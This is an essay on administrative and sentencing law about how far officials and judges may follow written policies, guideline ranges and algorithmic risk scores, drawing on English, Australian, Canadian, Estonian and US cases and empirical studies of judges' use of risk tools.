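The example concerns adjudication, in which the parties have a right to present arguments, so it applies less directly to an office that sorts applications without a hearing. Endicott and Yeung extend the principle to executive officials but do not list every decision it covers. They also assume nobody can appeal against the program's results. With an appeal to a human tribunal, they say, the scheme would be an intermediate case and might be compatible with the rule of law.

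Sarid and Ben-Zvi look at the decision from the position of the person it affects. They describe an official who refuses someone a benefit and will not explain why, saying only when, by whom and under which laws she was appointed, and showing that she takes care to avoid bias. Even if this information is complete and accurate, she has not treated the applicant as a rational person who can understand and question what the state has done to him. In their view, an agency does no better if it explains only how it designed and tested an inscrutable model. They reject the defence that human brains are inscrutable too, arguing that people who ask for reasons want to know what justified a decision, not what brain chemistry caused it.

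Sarid and Ben-Zvi also consider the objection that evidence of a model's accuracy gives the agency a second-order reason to rely on it, even if the agency does not know the first-order reasons behind a prediction. The legal scholars Gersen and Vermeule have defended decisions on second-order grounds, mainly where the facts leave several options equally open. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that a prediction is different because some facts make one outcome more probable, and the agency is acting on those facts without disclosing them. This seems doubtful, because an official who knows only that a model is reliable is acting on its reliability, and the hidden facts explain why it is reliable. Their stronger reply is that even a good second-order reason leaves the applicant without an explanation of his own case. That is a drawback, although greater accuracy or speed may sometimes outweigh it.

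Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that courts and agencies have the same duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this duty harder to fulfil. For most of the 2010s, Dutch tax officials relied on a self-learning algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but were not told why a claim had received its score, so they could not see when nationality had raised a score and had no opportunity to refuse to act on it. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

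Defenders of consistent deference can answer that deciding accurately is also a way of respecting people. On the invented figures, the official would make 250 mistakes in 1,000 ordinary cases and the model would make 100. The additional 150 people could reasonably complain if an office detained them, or refused their claims, so that an official could give reasons of her own. Human officials also treat similar cases differently. Endicott and Yeung concede that adjudication by people contains a significant element of arbitrariness, which they consider worth accepting, but the people it harms are those who lose cases they should have won. Endicott and Yeung also value uniform treatment. They defend a single voting age, for instance, partly because it expresses citizens' equal standing, even though some people mature earlier than others.

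This reply is persuasive where someone has measured the model's accuracy and checked who bears the errors. It is a weaker answer to the 100 people about whom the model is wrong. Each of them needs to find the mistake in his own case, and the model's general accuracy gives him nothing to dispute. An office can meet part of his complaint by dividing the duty to justify the decision. The department can defend its choice of model and threshold, and the officer can defend her finding that the policy was meant for cases like his. She can honestly say that she believes he is high risk because the model predicts missed hearings better than she does. If he then asks why that risk justifies detaining him when he could report to a police station every week, she or her department must give a reason other than the model's prediction.

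## Written policy and the duty to keep an open mind

Departments used written policies to exclude reasons long before they had models. An office that receives thousands of applications writes a policy so that its staff need not argue each one from the beginning, and an official who follows it leaves aside some of what the applicant has to say. English administrative law allows this, but an official who applies a policy so rigidly that she no longer considers the individual case fetters her discretion, and a court can quash her decision. Judges have had to settle which reasons a policy may exclude, though they do not use Raz's vocabulary.

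### The £25 rule

In 1966 Parliament replaced tax allowances for investment with cash grants of 20% of the cost of new machinery and plant, or 40% in development areas. Parliament set conditions of eligibility but otherwise provided only that the Board of Trade "may" pay. The Board adopted a rule against paying for any single item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen sold gas in returnable metal cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it spent over £4 million on them in three years. That amounts to roughly 200,000 cylinders and at least £800,000 in possible grants. The Board also thought the cylinders were used mainly for distribution. In 1967 it told the company that even if a court found the equipment eligible, it would "feel bound to refuse to make a grant".

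The House of Lords ruled largely against the company in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). Lord Reid found nothing in the Act to guide the choice among eligible applicants. The minister could therefore adopt a limiting rule, as long as he did not act in bad faith or so unreasonably that he had not genuinely exercised his discretion. The company relied on a 1919 case in which Lord Justice Bankes contrasted two kinds of tribunal. One hears the applicant and then applies its policy unless his case is exceptional, while the other resolves never to hear applications of a certain kind. Reid accepted the contrast but did not think it should be applied literally in every case. He reasoned that a large department that has dealt with many similar applications will develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule. He saw no objection to this if the department was "always willing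 to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing. The ministry's officers met this standard because they had considered everything the company put to them.

This test lets a policy exclude many arguments. The company's main argument against the rule was that its total spending was large. Viscount Dilhorne answered that Parliament could not have intended to give a bulk buyer a grant that was unavailable to someone buying fewer of the same cylinders. Once the ministry has considered and rejected that argument, an officer can refuse the next bulk buyer without weighing it again, however much that buyer has spent. The rule works as an exclusionary reason for arguments of this sort. Raz's point about double counting supports this, because the ministry has already taken the argument into account.

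A policy may not exclude a consideration that nobody has yet dealt with. Suppose a firm orders a gauge at £26, and a late supplier discount cuts the price to £24. The ministry may never have thought about discounts, so the officer has to ask whether the rule should apply. The ministry's answer then becomes part of its policy, and the next firm with a discount has nothing new to say. The policy therefore excludes more reasons as the ministry hears more cases.

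"Something new" could mean either a new argument for changing the policy or an unusual fact about one applicant. Reid expressly mentioned arguments for changing the policy, whereas Bankes had spoken of something exceptional in the applicant's case. Dilhorne doubted that Bankes's words suited a grant scheme. He thought it pointless to make the Board consider applications that its policy bound it to refuse, though people could still ask it to change the policy. On that view, an officer could treat the facts of a case as Clara treats Mr Hale's hospital report, and the applicant would have to persuade whoever wrote the policy to change it. Dilhorne did not have to decide the point, because the ministry had listened.

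### When a closed mind reaches the right answer

The Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) is hard to reconcile with Dilhorne's doubt. According to Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, Ms Hippolyte had applied many times for permission to remain in Britain, most recently under the Windrush Scheme. The Home Office refused because she had not lived in the country continuously for the required period. When her lawyers complained that officials had not exercised their discretion, the Home Office replied that it had not thought discretion appropriate because she did not meet a mandatory requirement. It had a separate policy for granting leave outside the ordinary rules and schemes. The court held that there are no factors to which a decision-maker may close her ears. A department may have a policy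 on how people should ask for discretion, but it cannot insist on considering only requests made on a particular form.

The High Court had also found that the Home Office fettered its discretion, but it gave Ms Hippolyte no remedy. By statute, a court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The Court of Appeal reversed the refusal, even though it accepted that her application might well fail again. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) quotes an earlier 2025 judgment in which Lord Justice Lewis warned courts against predicting what an authority would have done without its mistake. When an authority has failed to exercise its discretion, the court should normally quash the decision and send the case back.

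English law therefore treats fettering as a fault whether or not it changes the result. Clara has fettered her discretion even if Mr Hale's file supports refusal. Ben probably hasn't fettered his, since an official may give a policy great weight as long as something could outweigh it. Detailed policies can also be lawful. Local Government Lawyer's *Judges allow appeal by council over whether it fettered its discretion* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld Bradford council's policy on penalties and discounts for landlords who commit housing offences.

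Clara's attitude is hard to prove, however. The Home Office had written that it thought discretion inappropriate, and few departments will put such a view in writing again. Capsticks advises authorities not to state or imply in letters that a discretion "does not apply". An authority could follow that advice by changing how its officials decide, or by changing only the wording of its letters.

### Letting another body decide

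In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from good farmland. The housing minister decided planning appeals, and his policy was to refuse permission on such land if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision because the policy had in effect given it to a minister with no power to make it. The housing minister could have consulted his colleague and given great weight to the answer, but he was wrong to let the objection settle the matter.

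*Lavender* is the closest precedent for handing a decision to an outside source, but a later dispute about a score turned out differently. The Audit Commission, which rated English councils, scored Ealing council as "good" on its own points system. Another regulator, the Commission for Social Care Inspection, had given Ealing's social services no stars, so the Audit Commission's rules capped the council's overall rating at "weak", two grades lower. In *The CPAs Achilles heel*, Cirell and Bennett explain that the High Court applied *Lavender*, under which it is ordinarily unlawful for a body to adopt a policy of doing what another body wants. According to Community Care, the judge called the downgrade "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision".

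The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council* and found no unlawful delegation. *Curtain falls on Ealing review* (Cirell and Bennett, 2005) summarises the court's reasoning that the Audit Commission must have known how the inspectorate combined its measures, must have been content with the weightings, and so had adopted them as its own. Cirell had advised Ealing, so the article gives the losing side's view, but two of its complaints are serious. The first is that the Audit Commission had never claimed to have adopted the weightings. The second is that the inspectorate's publications indicated that its chief inspector had a final discretion over each council's stars. If so, nobody could have adopted the result in advance by accepting a formula.

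The agriculture minister could object for any reason he liked, so the housing minister did not know what he was committing himself to. A model with fixed weights is more predictable, and a department that has studied one could say, as the court said of the Audit Commission, that it has made the weightings its own. A department that licenses a secret formula would find this much harder to argue. So would one whose supplier updates the model every month, unless someone in the department examines each new version.

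Knowing the weightings may not be enough either, because a department also has to decide which mistakes it can accept. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a toy example of a system that looks for pictures of suns among 14 suns and nine lightning bolts. It picks out four suns and three bolts. Its overall accuracy is 10 out of 23, because it correctly picks four suns and correctly rejects six bolts. If the suns were fraudulent benefit claims, ten of the 14 frauds would escape and three of the seven people under suspicion would be honest. A department might tolerate one of these failures and not the other, but it could not tell from a supplier's figure for overall accuracy how common each was.

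### The duty to follow a policy

The law discussed so far limits how closely officials may follow policy. Since *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as Britain's highest court, has also required officials to follow a published policy unless they have good reason to depart from it. The case concerned foreign prisoners whom the Home Office wanted to deport after their sentences. The Home Office's published policy was to presume release in the meantime, but officials were secretly applying a near-blanket policy of detention. The court held that the secret policy was unlawful, but the majority awarded only nominal damages because the Home Office could lawfully have detained the two claimants anyway. A court deciding whether to quash a decision should normally avoid predicting whether officials acting lawfully would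 have reached the same result, but here that prediction reduced the damages.

In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), a student needed bank statements covering 28 days but sent statements covering 22. An internal instruction told caseworkers to ask for missing statements in a series before refusing. The caseworker refused his application without asking, and the Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful, even though Mr Mandalia did not know about the instruction when he applied.

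The duty to follow a written policy is compatible with the duty to keep an open mind. Luo (2025), in *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey's Judgments*, explains that a policy must first be flexible enough not to fetter discretion, and that the *Mandalia* duty to follow it then applies unless there is good reason not to. The Court of Appeal considered this in *Duke of Sussex -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). After Prince Harry gave up royal duties, RAVEC, the committee responsible for protective security, decided that he should no longer receive the same publicly funded protection in Britain. RAVEC normally sought an assessment from a Risk Management Board before such decisions, but did not do so in his case. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025) report that the court found the special arrangements for him were a good reason for the departure.

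Goudie (2025), in *Departure from Policy*, describes two sliding scales for deciding how good a reason for departing from a policy must be. One concerns the policy, which may be anything from a formal publication to an informal practice. The other concerns how much respect the court owes the decision-maker's judgement, with some weight due to experienced specialists. A court can reject the reason for a departure without finding the departure irrational.

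The two lines of cases limit exclusion in different ways. Reid's test depends on the kind of reason an applicant offers, because an old argument remains excluded however much force it has in his case. That is close to Raz's idea of scope. The *Mandalia* duty depends more on strength, since a sufficiently good reason can justify a departure even if its kind is familiar, and Schauer's presumptive rules are a better description of it. Together they make a policy a reason that excludes only in part:

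| What the official has in front of her | What she may do |
|---|---|
| An argument that the department has already heard and answered | Apply the policy without weighing the argument again |
| A circumstance that the department has never considered | Consider it, though she may still refuse |
| A serious argument that the policy should change | Listen to it or pass it on to someone who can, without having to agree |
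| Her own belief that the published policy is too generous | Leave it aside and follow the policy |
| A secret instruction that contradicts the published policy | Follow the published policy |
| A good reason for an exception | Depart from the policy, with fair warning if the departure harms the applicant |

The *Mandalia* duty, in the fourth row, often forbids an official to act on her view that the policy is wrong, even when she has discretion over the case. An exclusion can therefore protect an applicant from an unsympathetic official, as well as prevent him from being heard.

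### Software as policy

Simple software may be little more than a policy in another form. Williams notes that even a hand-drawn decision tree is an algorithm, and public authorities have long used such trees. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, has applied the law on fettering to more complex systems in two speeches. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggested that where Parliament has given someone a discretion, it "may be illegitimate" to adopt a system that the person does not oversee. Sales (2025) changed "illegitimate" to "unlawful" in the equivalent passage of *AI and Public Law*. The speeches bind no court, but they are the most detailed indication so far of how a senior British judge might approach the question.

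Sales worries that officials will follow an algorithmic result without thinking. A claimant may have a relevant feature that nobody trained the system to handle, and the official must not refuse to consider it. He thinks the law on fettering may therefore allow AI only as an aid, such as a system that flags applications for a person to examine. He suggests that an official can lawfully use a system if she can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. Courts should also ask whether she considered how the system performs in live use and how important the factors outside it are. These conditions are stricter than Reid's, because the ministry's officers only had to remain willing to listen, while an official using a model would have to show that she had considered these matters.

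The extra strictness has some justification. The £25 rule had one input, the price, and anyone could see what it omitted. A model with 200 inputs may fit each claimant much better, but it also cannot take account of a fact outside those inputs, and its detail makes the omission harder to notice. Reid's justification for precise rules also applies poorly to models. He trusted a department that had dealt with many similar applications because its officials had heard the arguments and answered them. A model trained on those applications has data about how they ended. If past officials accepted a certain excuse but nobody recorded it as an input, the model cannot apply their answer to the next person who offers it.

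Sales also gives the case for consistency, citing *Lumba* and *Mandalia*. He says courts should be mindful of how far automated systems can help authorities apply a policy evenly. An official with 40 colleagues cannot check her reasoning against all their past decisions. On this argument, a system that accurately implements a published policy may help her obey the law, and she would need a good reason to override the system. The argument is persuasive for a system that applies the policy's own criteria. It is weaker for a predictive score, because officials who follow the score consistently are not necessarily following the policy consistently, unless the policy told them to use the score.

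Delegating decisions to software raises a separate difficulty. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, British courts allow officials to exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. Sales warns against assuming that this extends to software, and data protection law also requires a specific legal basis for wholly automated decisions. In the 2024 speech, Sales added that if an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and have a human official retake it. This presumption would help with the problem of proof, because the authority would lose if it did not know what its officials had deferred to.

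### Whether anyone made a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether a tax office had made a decision at all. A tax officer had entered some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter telling Mr Pintarich that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, inclusive of interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, saying that the letter was a mistake. A majority of the court held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology and that a person who receives such a letter is entitled to treat it as a decision.

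Clara decides to follow the recommendation, so a court can ask whether she fettered her discretion by closing her mind. Under the majority's test, however, there may be no decision to review if a system sends out refusals that nobody has thought about. But the officer in *Pintarich* had not meant to waive anything, and the case does not settle what happens when a department deliberately sets up a system to decide. Legislatures can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as an official's, as Australia's has done in several statutes.

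Canadian judges have usually inquired no further once they found that a human made the decision. Immigration officers use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that gathers details from many applications so that officers can process them quickly. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that software had decided his application. The Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the input, and that the court had to determine whether the decision was reasonable on the record. This review protects applicants against bad reasons but does little to detect deference, because an officer who adopted whatever the tool presented could still leave a reasonable-looking record.

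Estonia's Supreme Court went further in a 2023 case about felling in protected forest. Owners notify the Environmental Board before they cut trees, and the Board's system had approved many notifications automatically. The court held that automated permissions must meet the same legal standards as those an official grants, so an official has to take over when the program cannot assess something the law makes relevant, such as the effect on a protected habitat. On this approach, the authority must know which cases its program cannot handle and send them to a person, and it is not enough that someone could have intervened.

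### Binding in practice

American law protects the individual differently. A federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a draft and consider the public's comments. It can issue guidance without doing so if the guidance leaves its officials free to decide otherwise. Courts therefore ask whether the guidance is binding in practice. In *Appalachian Power v EPA* (2000), the guidance ended with a standard disclaimer that it created no rights or duties. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that, despite such a disclaimer, a document is binding in practice if the agency's field staff treat it as controlling.

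The same court had already applied this approach to a model in *McLouth Steel v Thomas* (1988). A steel company had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to remove its waste from the list of hazardous materials, and the agency used a mathematical model to predict how far contaminants would spread through groundwater. The agency had described the model as one tool among others, but the court found that it treated the results as binding and so should have opened the model to public comment first. The judges compared what the agency had announced with how it decided petitions. That comparison is better evidence of deference than an official's assurance that she kept an open mind.

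The American remedy differs from the British one, because an agency that has followed the full procedure may then exclude a great deal. In *Heckler v Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a grid that the Social Security Administration used in disability claims. The grid combined a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity, and its output settled whether there were enough jobs that such a person could do. The agency did not have to argue about the labour market again for every claimant, but the facts about the person stayed open, and each claimant could still offer evidence about her own capacity and try to show that the grid did not fit her.

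Software can also narrow a decision without producing an output to defer to. The Social Security Administration requires the state examiners who make initial disability decisions to use eCAT, the electronic Claims Analysis Tool. It takes the examiner through the legal steps in order, from whether the claimant is working to whether the claimant could do some other job, and turns the entries into a written explanation of the decision. The examiner remains responsible for the decision. The prompts can help claimants by making it harder to skip a required step, but they also affect which reasoning gets recorded. A point that fits none of the prompts takes extra time to explain and may be left out. A later reviewer then cannot tell whether the examiner rejected that point or never thought of it.

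## Sentencing guidelines and risk scores in American courts

Federal judges sentence people convicted of crimes using a larger grid than the one Social Security uses to decide whether jobs exist that a disabled claimant could do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) recounts that Congress set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines that would standardise punishment, and that the Commission published its first manual in 1987. The manual bound judges for about 17 years. Since 2005 it has only advised them, though they must still work out what it recommends before they sentence anyone. This change offers a rare chance to see how a rule affects decisions after it can no longer exclude other reasons.

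### How the guidelines produce a range

An invented defendant, Mr Dent, robs a bank of $4,000 with a gun in his coat, which he never points at anyone. He pleads guilty early enough to spare the prosecution a trial. The manual gives each offence a base level, and facts about the crime and the plea then raise or lower it:

| Fact | Levels |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 |
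| Dent had a gun | +5 |
| He accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early | −3 |
| Final offence level | 24 |

Dent's earlier 18-month sentence for burglary adds three criminal history points, which puts him in category II of six. According to the reference site PolicyRisk, the sentencing table has 43 offence levels, and level 24 in category II gives a range of 57 to 71 months. With a clean record, Dent would face 51 to 63 months. If he had gone to trial and lost, his level would have stayed at 27 and his range would be 78 to 97 months. The calculation does not include the children he supports or the likely effect of prison on him.

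### From a binding rule to a starting point

Until 2005 a federal statute required judges to sentence within the range unless they found a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree" that the Commission had not adequately considered. "Of a kind" resembles Lord Reid's "something new", because it depends on the type of reason. "To a degree" allows a familiar reason that is unusually strong, as Schauer's presumptive rules do. The manual also barred judges from considering race, sex or religion. They could not ordinarily consider education, employment or family ties either, so Dent's care for his children could shorten his sentence only if it was extraordinary.

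The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *United States v. Booker* (2005). On the jury's verdict, Freddie Booker's range for dealing in crack cocaine was 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in a further 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to between 360 months and life, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Court held that binding guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial because a judge's own findings could raise the maximum sentence. Its reasoning had little to do with judges' discretion. As a remedy, a different majority of the justices struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding.

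In two 2007 decisions, the Supreme Court clarified how courts should use the advisory guidelines. *Rita* allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. *Gall* barred trial judges from presuming this, but required them to begin by calculating the range correctly and to give stronger reasons for larger variances. A variance is a sentence outside the range based on the general statutory factors, which include the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's history, public safety and the need to treat similar offenders alike. A judge may therefore consider Dent's children without finding that the family circumstances are extraordinary.

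*Kimbrough* (2007) went further, because it concerned disagreement with the guidelines themselves. The guidelines treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, so Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228 to 270 months, while the same quantity of powder would have given 97 to 106. The judge thought the ratio unjust and imposed 180 months, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. An English official who thinks a published policy too generous must normally follow it anyway, but a federal judge may act on her view that a guideline is too harsh for ordinary cases. The Court observed that the Commission had taken the ratio from a statute instead of following its usual practice of studying past sentences, and the Court left open whether other guidelines might deserve more respect. Raz's dependence thesis supports that distinction, because a directive has a better claim to replace a judge's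 reasons if the people who wrote it first examined those reasons.

Until 1 November 2025, the manual set out three steps. Judges calculated the range, considered departures (the grounds the manual recognised for leaving that range), and then turned to the statutory factors. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had come to rely on the third step, so the Commission removed the second. It kept a few of the departure provisions in another form, such as the one for defendants who help prosecutors. Under the two remaining steps, described in the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025), the judge calculates the advisory range and then chooses a sentence after considering all the statutory factors.

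### How many sentences still fall within the range

Judges imposed roughly 65% to 70% of federal sentences within the guideline range in the last few years before *Booker*, and about 60% in the first years afterwards. Before *Booker*, most sentences outside the range were reductions that prosecutors had sought or accepted, so the binding rule had a large exception that judges did not control. The share within the range was 48.6% in the 2016 fiscal year, 41.9% in 2022 and 51.5% in 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. According to the Commission's *Quarterly Data Report*, figures from 2018 onwards do not always match earlier ones, so long comparisons need some care.

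The latest share of sentences within the guidelines range depends heavily on immigration offences, which made up 24,927 of the 66,036 cases in 2025. Judges sentenced 69.8% of immigration offenders within the range. Without these cases the share falls to 40.3%, and for drug trafficking it is 29.0%. The recent rise may therefore owe as much to which cases prosecutors bring as to any change in how judges decide.

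Judges went below the guideline range with the prosecution's support in 25.2% of all cases, below it without that support in 18.6%, and above it in 4.8%. On these figures, judges go below the range on their own initiative about four times as often as they go above it, and the range restrains leniency more than severity.

After *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, some sentences moved outside the guideline ranges, but a large share stayed within them. This suggests that the guidelines had not worked only by excluding judges' own reasons. Judges probably stayed within the ranges partly because they agreed with them, since the Commission had based many of them on what judges were already doing. Lawyers also negotiate pleas with the range in mind, and a judge who stays inside it has less to explain and less reason to fear an appeal.

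Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it even when it carries no information. In a 2006 study, the psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a fictional shoplifter after rolling loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand. Those who rolled a total of three gave about five months on average, and those who rolled nine gave about eight. Mark Bennett, then a federal judge in Iowa, relied on such research in 2014 when he proposed that judges settle on a tentative sentence before seeing the guidelines range. His proposal is in some tension with *Gall*, under which judges calculate the range first.

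Suppose a judge would have given Dent 36 months on the statutory factors alone, but gives him 50 after seeing the guideline range of 57 to 71. If anchoring caused the change, the range has not excluded her other reasons, since a strong enough fact about Dent would still change her decision. But she has not exactly weighed the range either, because it influenced her without her noticing and she never accepted it as a reason.

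Sceptics can answer that the range, unlike a dice roll, is relevant because it gives the judge some information about how others sentence robbers like Dent. The statute directs her to avoid unjustified disparities, so correct weighing may require a move from 36 months to 50. The dice study also used a short written case with nobody arguing for a lower number. National figures cannot separate these explanations, though differences between districts suggest that anchoring is not the full explanation. Judges in southern and northern Georgia began with the same kind of calculation in 2025, but they sentenced within the range in 75.0% and 35.1% of cases respectively, although the types of case differ.

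In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court had to decide how much the advisory range matters. Marvin Peugh's range was 30 to 37 months under the manual in force when he committed fraud and 70 to 87 months under the one in force at his sentencing, and he received 70. The majority held that using the later manual amounted to increasing his punishment retroactively, because the range still shapes what judges do. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that advisory guidelines influence judges without legally constraining them. Both sides could be right about the facts. A range can stop excluding judges' other reasons and still keep most of its influence, so errors in it matter. For example, inflation could move a fraud of the same real value into a higher bracket while the dollar thresholds stayed fixed. Davis Vanguard's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal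 Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission voted to adjust the thresholds for inflation after more than ten years.

### Considering a score without letting it decide

The federal guideline range, given in months, combines a measure of the crime with a measure of the person's criminal record. A risk score estimates only the likelihood of reoffending. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS gives separate scores from one to ten for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and Loomis scored high on all three.

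The report warned that nobody should use the scores to decide whether to imprison Loomis or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed consecutive terms that included six years in prison.

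Loomis argued that this denied him due process for three reasons: Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy; the score described groups rather than him; and it took account of his sex. Justice Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments. She reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his past, such as the entry recording 12 arrests, and could argue that the score was wrong. A judge who also considered other factors could still give him an individual sentence. Allowing for sex made the predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

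The court attached limits to its approval. Judges may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

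- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately place minority offenders in higher-risk classes.
- The comparison group is national, no one has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
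- The tool was meant for corrections staff, who decide on matters such as treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to reconcile. The same opinion lets judges use a low score to divert someone from prison, which is surely using the score in deciding whether to incarcerate him. The opinion is consistent if a score may count only in favour of leniency, or if "determine" means "settle on its own", but it does not clearly adopt either reading.

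"Determinative" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose the reasons for probation weigh 6, the crime and the defendant's record weigh 5 against it, and the score adds 2 to that side. The judge refuses probation by 7 to 6. The score is the lightest reason, but without it the defendant would have received probation. If a determinative factor is one that changes the outcome, judges may consider scores only when they make no difference. If it is one that settles the matter by itself, the rule forbids judges to treat a score as Clara treats a recommendation but lets them weigh it. The second reading seems better, and Chief Justice Roggensack's concurrence supports it, since she would let judges consider COMPAS but not rely on it. However, the court supported its conclusion with evidence that fits the first reading, the trial judge's statement at a later hearing that without the score the sentence "would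 have been exactly the same".

### Whether a list of other factors proves anything

Three judges could sentence Loomis to the same term in different ways. The first decides on prison before she sees the risk score. The second is leaning towards probation until she sees it. The third sees the score, stops considering alternatives and then looks for reasons to write down. All three can truthfully cite a serious crime and a bad record on supervision, as judges can for most defendants who might go to prison. The list of reasons shows that there were other grounds for the sentence, but not how the judge reached it.

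The other factors a judge cites may not be independent of the score. COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites a man's 12 arrests and then the score may be citing the arrests twice. The trial judge in *Loomis* said he had used the score to corroborate his view. The score could do so only by adding information about how well a record like the defendant's predicts reoffending, and both the judge and the defence had little information about that. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS, had received few answers when it asked about the tool at the hearing, and had then refused a brief from Northpointe. She would have required judges to record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses in each case. That requirement would show more about how a judge understood the score, but a judge could still defer to the score and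 then write a careful paragraph about its weaknesses.

The trial judge's assurance that he would have given the same sentence without the score is also weak evidence. He gave it after sentencing, when Loomis was asking him to reopen the sentence, and people are poor at identifying what influenced their decisions. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who doubts that judges can follow the instructions at all, since a high score will make a lenient sentence much less likely, other things being equal. Requiring judges to name other grounds has some value, because they must at least open the file. An appeal court can also overturn a sentence that rests on the score alone, though only judges who are careless about what they write will be caught.

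In *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), Virginia's appeals court upheld a sentence without asking how far the judge had relied on the defendant's risk score. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reports that the score had lengthened the recommended sentence, and that the judge preferred this recommendation to the shorter one without the score. The court upheld the sentence because it fell within the statutory limits of two to ten years. A single case could hardly have shown how much the score mattered, but researchers have compared thousands of Virginia sentences to see whether similar defendants fare differently when their scores differ.

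### Virginia's checked box

Virginia adopted a risk tool statewide in 2002 to relieve pressure on its prisons. The legislature wanted to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk and divert them to probation, community sanctions or, for those facing prison, a shorter jail term. The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. Judges saw the result as a checked box on the guidelines cover sheet. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines range, but a recommendation for diversion widened that range. Judges therefore complied with the guidelines whether they followed the recommendation or ignored it, and did not have to explain their choice.

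Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders barely changed, from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, while the strictest diverted around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of immigration detention, cites Stevenson and Doleac's research as showing that judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. Judges therefore diverted 43% of the defendants the tool recommended for diversion, compared with 27% of those it recommended against. This 16-point gap is a rough upper limit on the tool's influence, because judges would have diverted more of the low-risk group anyway.

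These rates rule out general deference, but in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges did change their sentencing in response to the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises the pattern as longer sentences for high scores and shorter ones for low scores, an effect that faded over time. Sentences also differed sharply between people just above and just below the low-risk cut-off, whose scores would have been nearly identical. Because gains for one group can almost cancel out losses for another, an office that tracked only its overall diversion rate would have concluded that nobody was using the tool.

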